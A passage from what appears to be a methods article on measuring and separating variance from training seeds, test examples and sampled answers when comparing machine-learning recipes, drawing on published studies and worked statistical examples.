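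On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 spread is below the limit, but part of it reflects real differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the runs, and a spread that large occurred by chance only 0.2% of the time. With 50 runs, that p-value corresponds to an observed variance about 1.7 times the chance level, so about 40% of the variance is real, equivalent to a spread of only about 0.1 points. For BiT, pairs of runs gave different labels to 25.3% of the ObjectNet images, which caps the chance spread at 0.26 points, about half the observed spread. But the BiT runs used three methods of setting the new layer's initial weights, with ten runs each, so some of their spread may come from the method rather than the seed.

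The medical examples are weaker. Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The new-camera set had 287 images and the standard set had 3,712, a difference that by itself would make the spread due to chance about 3.6 times as large on the new-camera set. D'Amour and colleagues found a significant difference between the two spreads (p = 0.007), but the set sizes alone could produce such a difference. For a skin-condition classifier, they accounted for group size by shuffling the skin-type labels among the test images. Only one of four skin types varied more than the shuffled groups (p = 0.03), and four tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time.

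### A gap that recurs on three shifted sets

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. They fine-tuned each network on one of four kinds of object (squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs) and tested it on all four. They ran each configuration with five seeds and reported the median.

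A transformer fine-tuned on squiggles had median accuracies of 97.7%, 99.1% and 96.7% on the three shifted sets, but one of its five runs did substantially worse on all three. The runs of a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters split similarly, into three good runs and two bad ones. All five runs of a configuration started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples.

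Each test set had 6,400 images but only 100 different objects. Even if every object counted as a single example, chance would give a spread of at most 5 points, and far less for runs that score near 100%. The same run coming last on all three sets is further evidence, because the sets contain different objects, but it would be weak evidence without the large gap. If a run's ranks on the three sets were unrelated, the same run would still come last on all of them one time in 25, and Tartaglini and colleagues picked these two cases from 24 configurations.

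Five seeds are enough to show that a recipe can produce both outcomes, but too few to estimate closely how often it produces each. One bad run in five is compatible with a failure rate from 0.5% to 72%, and two in five with a rate from 5% to 85%. Five seeds are also too few to show whether runs fall into two distinct types or along a continuous range with a long lower tail. All three shifted sets test the same relation, so the gap may not extend to other kinds of shift.

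### Nested seeds

Many models go through two stages of training, and each stage has its own seed. In a nested design, researchers pretrain several copies of a model and fine-tune each copy several times. Fine-tuned models from the same copy can differ only because of fine-tuning, so their variance estimates the fine-tuning part, $\sigma_F^2$. With $m$ fine-tunings per copy, the copies' average scores have a variance of

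$$\sigma_P^2 + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{m},$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ is the part due to pretraining. Suppose the averages over four fine-tunings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and models from the same copy have one of 4 points. The pretraining variance is then 9 − 16/4 = 5 squared points, or a spread of 2.2 points. Treating the 3 points as the effect of pretraining would overstate it.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy $m = 20$ times on MNLI. They reported the $F$ statistic, which is $m$ times the variance of the copies' averages divided by the variance within copies. $F$ is about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. The share of variance due to pretraining is $(F-1)/(F-1+m)$.

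| Test | $F$ | Share due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 1.7 | 3% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 20.2 | 49% |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.0 | 36% |
| MNLI with spelling errors | 25.1 | 55% |

Five copies leave these shares very uncertain. For HANS, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 67%.

A large $F$ also does not prove that the copies differ in true accuracy. On the other kinds of MNLI text, all 100 models scored between 83.8% and 84.7%, a range that chance alone could produce, yet $F$ was 20. Models from the same copy tend to get the same examples right, as the MultiBERTs do, so a lucky choice of test examples raises all 20 of their scores. At the MultiBERTs' rates of agreement on MNLI, this effect alone would give an $F$ of about 12. The pretraining seed clearly affects which examples a model gets right, but that need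 not make one copy better at the task. A split-half test of the copies' average scores could show whether any of them has a real advantage. The problem hardly matters for HANS, where the spread between runs is many times the chance level.

A pattern in the disagreements is the best evidence in these language experiments that runs learned different solutions. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five copies to rate how similar two sentences are, then tested pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". Across 100 models, the correlation between how strongly a model associated a profession with women and the share of women who work in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The team then compared 20 fine-tunings of one copy to find the main way their ratings differed. At its extremes, that pattern separated models that treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as a contradiction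 from models that didn't. It accounted for only 22% of the variation in ratings, so much of the rest may be scatter.

### Crossed seeds and interactions

A crossed design combines every value of one seed with every value of another, for example each set of initial weights with each data order. It can detect an interaction, where the effect of one seed depends on the value of the other. In the hypothetical example below, the interaction accounts for all the differences between runs.

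| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Initial weights B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | |

Neither set of weights is better on average, and neither is either order. Only the combination matters.

Dodge and colleagues crossed 25 sets of initial weights for BERT's final layer with 25 data orders. On MRPC, the scores of all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 0.061. The standard deviation averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Fixing the initial weights therefore removed about 10% of the variance, and fixing the order about 6%. The remaining 84% or so comes from particular combinations of weights and order, but with only one run per combination, it also includes test-set noise. Larger models may behave similarly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained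 1.3-billion-parameter language models from eight seeds and found substantial variation in benchmark scores even when only the initial weights changed.

Dodge and colleagues nonetheless concluded that some seeds are consistently better than others. They chose the best and worst seeds to compare after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the evidence. Only two of their eight comparisons remain significant after correcting for all the possible pairs. Better evidence for their conclusion is that one set of initial weights ranked among the top three on all four tasks. If the rankings on different tasks were unrelated, some set of weights would do this only about one time in 200.

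### Evidence from inside the networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the HANS differences among the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues had trained showed up in the runs' weights. They measured the loss barriers between pairs of runs on ordinary MNLI examples. They found little or no barrier between runs that did well on HANS, or between runs that did badly, but they did find one between good runs and bad ones.

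They then grouped the runs by these barriers alone, without using HANS. A run's position relative to the two groups predicted how well it handled the examples where matching words are misleading. Test-set noise on HANS could not produce that relationship. The runs are also unlikely to be rearranged copies of one network, since they all began from the same pretrained weights. However, the groups are not sharply separate, and runs near the boundary behave somewhat like the other group. Juneja and colleagues also acknowledge that the groups differ in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so part of the relationship could reflect performance on familiar data.

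In a more controlled experiment, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every acceptable string in the training data was correctly nested, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify the training data correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. The shifted test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis but faulty nesting, on which the counting rule scores 0% and the nesting rule 100%.

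All models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the shifted strings, changing only the initial weights or only the data order moved accuracy by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases. Binomial noise from testing on 1,000 strings has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

Of 30 one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 gave almost identical answers, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing one. That average score looks like guessing, so finding the rule required looking at individual answers.

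Li and colleagues could also predict behaviour from the models' attention, which controls how much each symbol in the string contributes to the answer. In some models, the attention on familiar strings marked the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Of the two- and three-layer models with this pattern, 96% scored above 50% on the shifted test. The models were trained with different settings, but the pattern still improved predictions after Li and colleagues accounted for those settings.

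An internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. When Li and colleagues forced the models to attend equally to every symbol, accuracy under distribution shift fell in models with one version of the pattern but rose in models with the more common version. The common version was a reliable sign of the nesting rule but interfered with applying it. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment using only familiar strings would have missed both effects.

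### Differences that arise in pretraining

Yang and Park combined repeated seeds with changes to the models' internals. They trained models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified cities by arbitrary numbers and never gave their coordinates, so a model had to infer their locations. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The shifted test mixed the two groups and counted an answer as right if it was within 10 degrees.

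The 278 models' shifted accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park describe this as a factor of seven, but the ratio is misleading because 0.07 is barely above the 0.06 expected from guessing. Always giving the most common angle scores 0.10, and models whose pretraining never related the two groups scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park count anything up to 0.205 as no generalisation. By that standard, only 22% of the models generalised.

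The scores are also peaks, the best results among repeated evaluations during fine-tuning. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, and stopping at the peak would require labels for the shifted data. One model peaked at 0.40 or more but ended fine-tuning at 0.23 or less.

Peaks inflate every model's score, but they would not make the same models score higher than the others each time. To check whether the same models did, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each.

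| Original score | Range over 14 fine-tunings | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.34–0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.30–0.40 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.34 |
| 0.205–0.30 | 0.17–0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.205–0.30 | 0.14–0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.205–0.30 | 0.09–0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.05–0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.07–0.10 | 0.08 |

The two best models stayed well above the two worst in every fine-tuning. Models in the middle were much less predictable, and one with an original score above 0.205 usually scored below 0.205.

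In this table, the pretraining seed accounts for 90% of the variance, but Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates that share. When they repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tunings of each, the share was 74%. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tunings of the same model. The pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed, but two typical pretrained models differ by far less than the full range of 0.07 to 0.50.

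The differences also recurred in other tests. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 models from the point at which each had first reached a fixed pretraining loss. The new scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining. The better and worse groups of models also kept the same order on each of the four kinds of question that mix the two sets of cities. Together with the repeated fine-tunings, these results are strong evidence that pretraining runs with nearly equal loss can differ in a lasting way.

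The evidence for an interaction between initial weights and data order is weaker. Yang and Park crossed the weights and orders of ten pretraining runs, which gave 90 new combinations. A run's original score correlated at −0.12 with the average score of its weights under other data orders, and at 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other weights. With only ten runs, either figure is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. Each combination was also pretrained only once. But the weights of the best original run averaged only 0.15 with other orders, which shows that good weights are not enough by themselves.

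An interaction could be real without certain weights suiting certain orders. Image classifiers diverge after almost any small change at the start of training. If these models do too, each new combination is a new random draw. The results fit this explanation, since 16% of the new combinations scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the original models.

### Changing what a run has learned

To test whether internal representations cause the differences, Yang and Park first supplied a correct one by adding each city's true coordinates to the model's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Shifted accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not from having an extra label for each city.

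They then copied representations between runs. Starting with a model that had poor accuracy under distribution shift, they trained it further to bring its activity in the fifth of its six layers closer to that of a teacher model with good accuracy under shift. They kept this objective during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor model to match the teacher's outputs instead.

| Treatment | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 |
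|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The gain is too large and consistent to be test-set noise. In another experiment with eight recipients, seven rose above 0.205. Extra pretraining without a teacher did not help. But the transfer was only partial, since the teacher had scored at least 0.40. It also depended on keeping the teacher's influence throughout fine-tuning. Without that, one of the two models peaked at 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10.

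These experiments establish that changing a model's representation can change how it generalises. It is less clear whether representations explain the original differences between seeds. Yang and Park used 274 models in turn as teachers for the same poor model. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under a modified form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the representation. But the seeds' original ranking came from ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the recipients' gains had a correlation of −0.21 with the teachers' scores under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning reshapes the representation more in some models than in others, so the final score depends on more than the quality of the pretrained representation. They also could not identify which property makes a representation good.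 Simple measures of its geometry had correlations of at most 0.16 with accuracy under distribution shift.

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of small language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had released nine further pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, and Yang and Park used ten runs each of the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models. Fine-tuning taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. Yang and Park then tested whether the models could name the country of 160 people for whom they had seen only the separate facts.

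The ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32. With 160 questions, binomial noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so ten equally good models could have a range of about 11 points, which is what Yang and Park observed. Those scores are therefore no evidence of a difference between pretraining seeds. The larger models scored between 0.30 and 0.54, a range of 24 points, which is about twice what chance would produce. Each was fine-tuned only once, so the excess could come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

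The copying result is stronger. Yang and Park fine-tuned the worst of the smaller models to match the representation in a late layer of a better model, the teacher. Accuracy rose to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the same procedure pulled the model towards its own original representation. Each of the four fine-tunings with a teacher beat all four without one. Copying an early layer gave no improvement. With the larger models, copying late layers beat the comparison in 22 of 24 settings, but these involved only two teachers and two recipients, all tested on the same 160 people. Yang and Park also chose late layers after an attempt with earlier ones failed.

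Here too, a model could be a good teacher without doing well under ordinary fine-tuning. One of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 when fine-tuned this way, the same as the weakest recipient.

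## Comparing training methods when runs and examples both vary

Most benchmark studies compare two training recipes, such as ordinary training and training on images with randomly altered colours, to see which gives higher accuracy under distribution shift. Researchers train a few runs with each recipe, test every run on the same examples and subtract one recipe's average accuracy from the other's. The difference would change if they trained new runs or collected new test examples.

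### The variance of a difference

Suppose researchers train $R$ runs of recipe A and $R$ runs of recipe B, and test them all on the same $n$ independent examples. Let $d_i$ be recipe A's success rate on example $i$ minus recipe B's. For each recipe, let $w$ be the mean per-example variance minus the real run variance, $v-\sigma^2$. It measures how erratically single runs succeed and fail on single examples. Over new runs and new examples, the difference between the two average scores has a variance of

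$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{R}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}{n}+\frac{w_A+w_B}{Rn}.$$

The run term, $(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/R$, is the variance from chance differences between runs, and only more runs reduce it. The example term, $\operatorname{Var}(d_i)/n$, is the variance from drawing examples that happen to suit one recipe, and only more examples reduce it. More runs or more examples reduce the interaction term. If the test covers several shifted domains, the difference between the recipes also varies across domains, and only more domains reduce the uncertainty this adds.

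Testing both recipes on the same examples keeps the example term small. Suppose both recipes average about 80%, their success rates vary across examples with a standard deviation of about 24 points, and the differences $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 shared examples, the example term is 400/500 = 0.8 squared points. With a separate test set of 500 for each recipe, it would be about 2.4, because one recipe could get easier examples than the other.

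Whether to add runs or examples depends on how unstable the recipes are. In the hypothetical case below, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are about 1,000 squared points each. The entries are standard errors of the difference, in percentage points.

| Design | Real spread of 3 points in each recipe | Real spread of 0.3 points in each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs per recipe, 500 examples | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 runs per recipe, 500 examples | 2.1 | 1.2 |
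| 3 runs per recipe, 1,000 examples | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Doubling either the runs or the examples halves the interaction term, so doubling the runs helps more exactly when the run term is larger than the example term. For the unstable recipes, the run term is 18/3 = 6 squared points and the example term is 0.8, so doubling the runs helps much more. With three runs per unstable recipe, even an unlimited test set would leave a standard error of 2.4 points. For the stable recipes, the run term is only 0.06, so doubling the examples helps more.

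Prices matter too. A fixed budget goes furthest when the ratio of spending on training to spending on examples equals

$$\frac{\text{run term}+\text{interaction term}}{\text{example term}+\text{interaction term}}.$$

If a run costs $100 and a labelled example costs $1, the smallest design above spends $600 on training and $500 on labelling, a training-to-labelling ratio of 1.2. The formula gives a ratio of 3.5 for the unstable recipes, so the next dollar should go to training. For the stable recipes it gives 0.65, so the next dollar should go to labelling.

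Papers usually give an error bar for such a difference that is calculated either from the variation between runs, which covers the run and interaction terms, or by resampling examples, which covers the example and interaction terms. For the unstable recipes with three runs and 500 examples, these error bars would be 2.7 and 1.5 points, while the full standard error is 2.8. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 3.1, a conservative estimate because it counts the interaction term twice.

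### How common comparison rules perform

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each arbitrary choice in an experiment contributes to the variation in scores. They used five tasks:

- classifying CIFAR-10 images
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- labelling each pixel of a photograph
- predicting how strongly fragments of protein bind to an immune molecule

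One study varied the choice of data, the initial weights, the data order, augmentation and dropout one at a time, repeating training 200 times for each source of randomness. It also ran automated searches for good training settings 20 times per search method, with up to 200 trials in each search.

Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation in results. The data order and repeated hyperparameter searches each contributed about as much as the initial weights. The total variation was similar in size to the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same tasks. This ranking may not hold under distribution shift, which the study did not set out to measure. Runs of the same recipe have differed by many times the binomial baseline on pixelated photographs and at the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital.

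Repeated runs are worth less when they share something arbitrary. If single scores have variance $V$ and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ because of what they share, the average of $k$ scores has a variance of

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

If the results of different runs have a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of them is no more reliable than the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found something close to this when they varied only the initial weights, as most papers do. Even in the task where this worked best, the average of a hundred such runs was no more reliable than the average of two complete repetitions, each with new data and a new search for settings.

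Varying everything except the search was far more effective. Depending on the task, a hundred runs were as informative as two to a hundred complete repetitions, and took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070. In a robustness comparison, a single lucky search can therefore give every run of one recipe an advantage that more seeds will not reveal.

They then simulated comparisons between two recipes, A and B, using the variances from their experiments. The true chance that one run of A beats one run of B ranged from 40% to 100%, and they counted a chance of 75% or more as a meaningful improvement.

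| Rule for declaring A better | False alarms | Meaningful improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, and A leads by a typical published improvement | about 10% | about 75% |
| 50 runs each, and A's average leads by a typical published improvement | under 5% | about 90% |
| 50 runs each, and A wins often enough | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than comparing single runs because the threshold was set at two standard deviations of a single score. A recipe with a 75% chance of winning leads by only about 0.95 standard deviations on average, so an accurate average will almost never reach the threshold, while a single noisy comparison sometimes reaches it by luck. Bouthillier and colleagues note that an ordinary $t$-test avoids this problem by basing its threshold on the variance and the number of runs.

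They recommend the rule in the bottom row. Under this rule, researchers pair each run of A with a run of B, count the share of pairs that A wins, and resample the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share. They declare A better if the interval's lower end is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. To keep both false alarms and misses near 5% when A's true chance of winning a pair is 75%, they need 29 runs of each recipe.

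The condition on the interval's upper end is lenient. A passes even if it wins only 20 of 29 pairs (69%), because the interval then runs from 52% to 86%.

The chance of winning is the right quantity for someone who will train once and use the result. If A averages two points more than B at a new hospital and each recipe has a spread of six points, a single run of A would beat a single run of B only 59% of the time. Someone who can train many runs and average their predictions would care more about the two-point difference in averages.

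Bouthillier and colleagues also advise drawing many random splits of the data instead of keeping one fixed test set. This helps less with shifted data, because the training set contains no shifted examples to move into the test set, and every run can already be tested on all the shifted examples available. New splits also can't make up for having few examples. Averaging over thousands of splits gives a precise value for the examples collected, but that value may still differ from the one for the population they were sampled from.

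### The multi-bootstrap, step by step

The multi-bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues resamples runs and examples together, so it requires every run's result on every example. Comparing two recipes means repeating the following steps at least a thousand times.

1. Draw runs of each recipe at random with replacement, as many as there were originally.
2. Draw $n$ test examples at random with replacement. Use these same examples for every run of both recipes.
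3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples, and average the scores for each recipe.
4. Subtract one average from the other and record the difference.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. The share that falls on the wrong side of zero serves as a p-value for the claim that one recipe is better. If researchers fine-tuned each pretrained copy several times, they average the results for each copy and resample copies, not individual fine-tuning runs. If the examples come in related groups, researchers resample whole groups rather than single examples.

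How researchers draw runs depends on whether the runs of the two recipes correspond. In a paired design, each run of recipe B starts from a finished run of recipe A, as when researchers give existing models extra training. If they draw run 7 of A, they also draw run 7 of B. In an unpaired design, they draw the runs of each recipe separately.

Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error. Suppose three models score 60, 66 and 72 before some extra training and 63, 70 and 74 after it. The gains are 3, 4 and 2 points, an average of 3 with a standard error of 0.6. Ignoring the pairing gives the same average gain but a standard error of 4.7, because the models differed so much to begin with.

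Sellam and colleagues used a paired design to test whether extra training on text with swapped pronouns reduces gender bias. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's choices and the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the original copies of the model and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. Although these ranges overlapped, most copies improved on their own starting point, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

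Giving two runs the same seed number is not enough to pair them. When recipes differ from the first training step, their runs soon diverge, just as two image classifiers diverge after a change to one weight, so their scores are probably almost unrelated. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt because they consider it harmless, but it can widen the confidence interval when there are few runs. With three runs per recipe, a paired $t$-test multiplies the standard error by 4.3 to get a 95% interval, while an unpaired test multiplies it by 2.8.

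Sometimes only one model is available from one of the training methods being compared. Sellam and colleagues had a single copy of the original BERT, and their own copies beat it on a question-answering test by 1.9 to 2.9 points. That interval accounts for variation between their copies and between questions. It supports the claim that their training method usually beats that model, but not that it beats the original method, because another run of the original method might have produced a better model.

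The method is also less reliable with few runs. In another paired comparison, Sellam and colleagues trained five copies of BERT for two million steps instead of one million. Average MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. Resampling five runs reproduces only four fifths of the variance between them on average, so that p-value is probably too small. Their proof that the method works assumes that the numbers of runs and examples both grow large.

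### Repeated answers are not repeated training

A language model that picks its words at random can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For a finished model, let $q_i$ be the chance that it answers question $i$ correctly. The variance of a single result is then

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\operatorname{Var}(q_i)+\text{mean of }q_i(1-q_i).$$

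$\operatorname{Var}(q_i)$ is the data variance, and the mean of $q_i(1-q_i)$ is the prediction variance. The equation has the same form as the one connecting the binomial and independent-errors baselines, but the probability for each example is now taken over many answers from one run instead of many runs of a recipe.

When two models answer the same questions, subtracting their results question by question cancels much of the data noise, because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. The prediction noise does not cancel, because the two models' random choices are unrelated and their prediction variances add. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired prediction noise usually exceeded the paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction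 noise.

The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the models' temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random as it increases. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise was larger at a high temperature and data noise was larger at a low one, but the total hardly changed.

When prediction noise dominates, asking each question many times makes a comparison much more sensitive. Wang's example is models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

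| Method of comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A simple statistical model that Wang fitted to many benchmarks explains the pattern. It assumes that the chances $q_i$ follow a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the evaluated model's overall accuracy. Most questions are then either very easy or very hard, and exactly half of the variance of a single result comes from differences in difficulty and half from random answers. Averaging removes the random half, and pairing removes the half due to difficulty if each question is equally hard for both models.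 Doing both leaves only the variance from differences in which questions are hard for each model.

Under the same model, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference in scores is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score when each question is answered once. On a 500-question test with scores near 50%, that standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

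None of this measures the spread between training runs. Once training has finished, randomness in the model's answer to one question doesn't affect its answer to another, so prediction noise averages out over a long test or over many repeats of a short one. A training seed, however, changes the weights that the model uses for every question. One seed can lower the chance of success on hundreds of questions at once, and adding questions or repeating them won't average out that effect.

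The variance formula shows exactly which part repeated answers reduce. For one recipe, suppose each of $R$ runs answers each of $n$ questions $L$ times. The recipe's interaction term then splits into

$$\frac{g}{Rn}+\frac{u}{RnL},$$

where $g$ is the variance in how well particular runs do on particular questions, beyond each run's general lead, and $u$ is the average prediction variance. Only the part with $u$ shrinks as $L$ grows. The run term, $\sigma^2/R$, does not contain $L$ at all.

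Suppose a team trains one model with each of two recipes and averages each model's score over many answers to the HumanEval problems. A four-point lead would be significant evidence that one model is better than the other at such problems. However, if the true accuracy of each recipe's models has a standard deviation of two points between runs, the difference between two models from equally good recipes would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Even with no other noise, the lead would have to exceed 5.5 points to be significant evidence that one recipe is better.

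Wang shows that averaging can make a comparison between two models that started from the same checkpoint much more precise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software problems, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem. It rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. This is strong evidence that the two trained models differ, but it does not show that training again with each method would give the same ranking.

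Most image classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, so they have no prediction noise. A researcher who reports "five runs" of a language model should say whether that means five separately trained models or five sets of answers from one model.

### Recent measurements of training noise

Training a large language model several times is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to estimate training noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with about a billion parameters each, ten differing in their initial weights and ten in their data order. They also measured how much a single run's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of such models covered a range of 1.7 points.

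Benchmarks whose scores jumped more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs. Across benchmarks, noise between late checkpoints correlated with noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Heineman and colleagues therefore measure noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores divided by their average, since this requires no extra training.

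Measuring the spread between checkpoints is a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but a high correlation with the spread between runs does not mean that the two are equal in size. The correlation would be perfect even if the spread between runs were always three times the spread between checkpoints. Late checkpoints of one run also share nearly all of their training. If a run learned an unhelpful shortcut early on, every late checkpoint would probably have it, and the scores could be steady while other seeds gave very different results, so a comparison of robustness still needs separate runs.

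Heineman and colleagues also note that an error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions can miss much of the noise. Some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ, have enough questions to keep the statistical error small, but their scores still vary a good deal between checkpoints.

Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 collections of training text using small models and checked how often pairs of collections kept the same order with larger models. One remedy they tested, averaging each model's last few checkpoints, raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 tasks.

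Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gives the correct answer sometimes helped far more. On one set of mathematics problems, agreement rose from 51%, about the same as a coin flip, to 90%. However, this probability measures something slightly different from accuracy, because a model can give the correct answer a higher probability and still choose a wrong one.

The three Greek scores come from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, changing only the seed between runs. The seed controlled the data order and the initial values of a small set of added weights. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling cannot explain the 7.7-point range. That range was larger than every difference the team had measured between single runs of different training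 recipes.

The paper's statement that training variance was roughly twice the sampling error compares a range, or a standard deviation, with the half-width of an interval. When both are expressed as standard deviations, the variation between runs (4.4 points) is about 2.5 times the sampling error, which makes its variance more than six times as large.

### How little three runs can establish

Three runs are sometimes enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a spread in scores. If the three Greek runs were equally good and their scores differed only through sampling error, a spread this wide would occur about once in 600 attempts, assuming independent questions. The true probability is even lower because all three runs used the same test.

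Three runs are too few to show how large the real spread is. The 95% interval for the Greek standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Nearly all the observed variance comes from one run, which did badly on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If a run either fails in this way or doesn't, one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

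This uncertainty also affects how many seeds to plan for. Assuming a true spread of 4.4 points, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that each recipe needs about 11 seeds to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points. For the 6.3-point difference, the same formula gives about 3 seeds at the low end of the interval for the spread and about 400 at the high end.

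With fewer runs, one recipe also needs a larger lead over another for the difference to be statistically significant. The table shows the lead required for an unpaired $t$-test at the usual 5% level, if both recipes have the same spread.

| Runs per recipe | Smallest significant lead, in standard deviations between runs | With a spread of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 18.9 points |
| 3 | 2.3 | 10.0 points |
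| 5 | 1.5 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.8 points |

A true difference of exactly this size would still go undetected about half the time. These thresholds also apply only to the test set used, because they leave out the example term.

A difference between training methods can be real even when it is smaller than the range between single runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one difference in accuracy that held up, a 6.9-point drop from adding a second phase of training on examples without reasoning. The drop is smaller than the 7.7-point range, but it comes from 15 separately trained models, and shuffling the models between the two groups produced a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time. Other measures hardly varied between seeds. All three runs reasoned in Greek, with median lengths of 132 to 152 words. Three runs may therefore be plenty for measuring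 some behaviours of a recipe, even when its accuracy is unstable.

### What to publish

A reader can separate variation between runs from variation between examples only if the researchers publish a table with the result of every run on every example. An overall average with an error bar is not enough, and the average of each run is only somewhat better.

| What the researchers publish | What a reader can then calculate |
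|---|---|
| Number of runs and the score of each | The observed spread, and an upper limit on how much of it chance could explain |
| Result of every run on every example | The independent-errors baseline, the real run variance, and all three terms of a comparison |
| Cluster label of each example | Uncertainty for new templates, passages or slides |
| Domain label of each example | Whether a run's lead holds across domains |
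| Every repeated answer, if the model answers at random | Prediction noise, separately from training noise |

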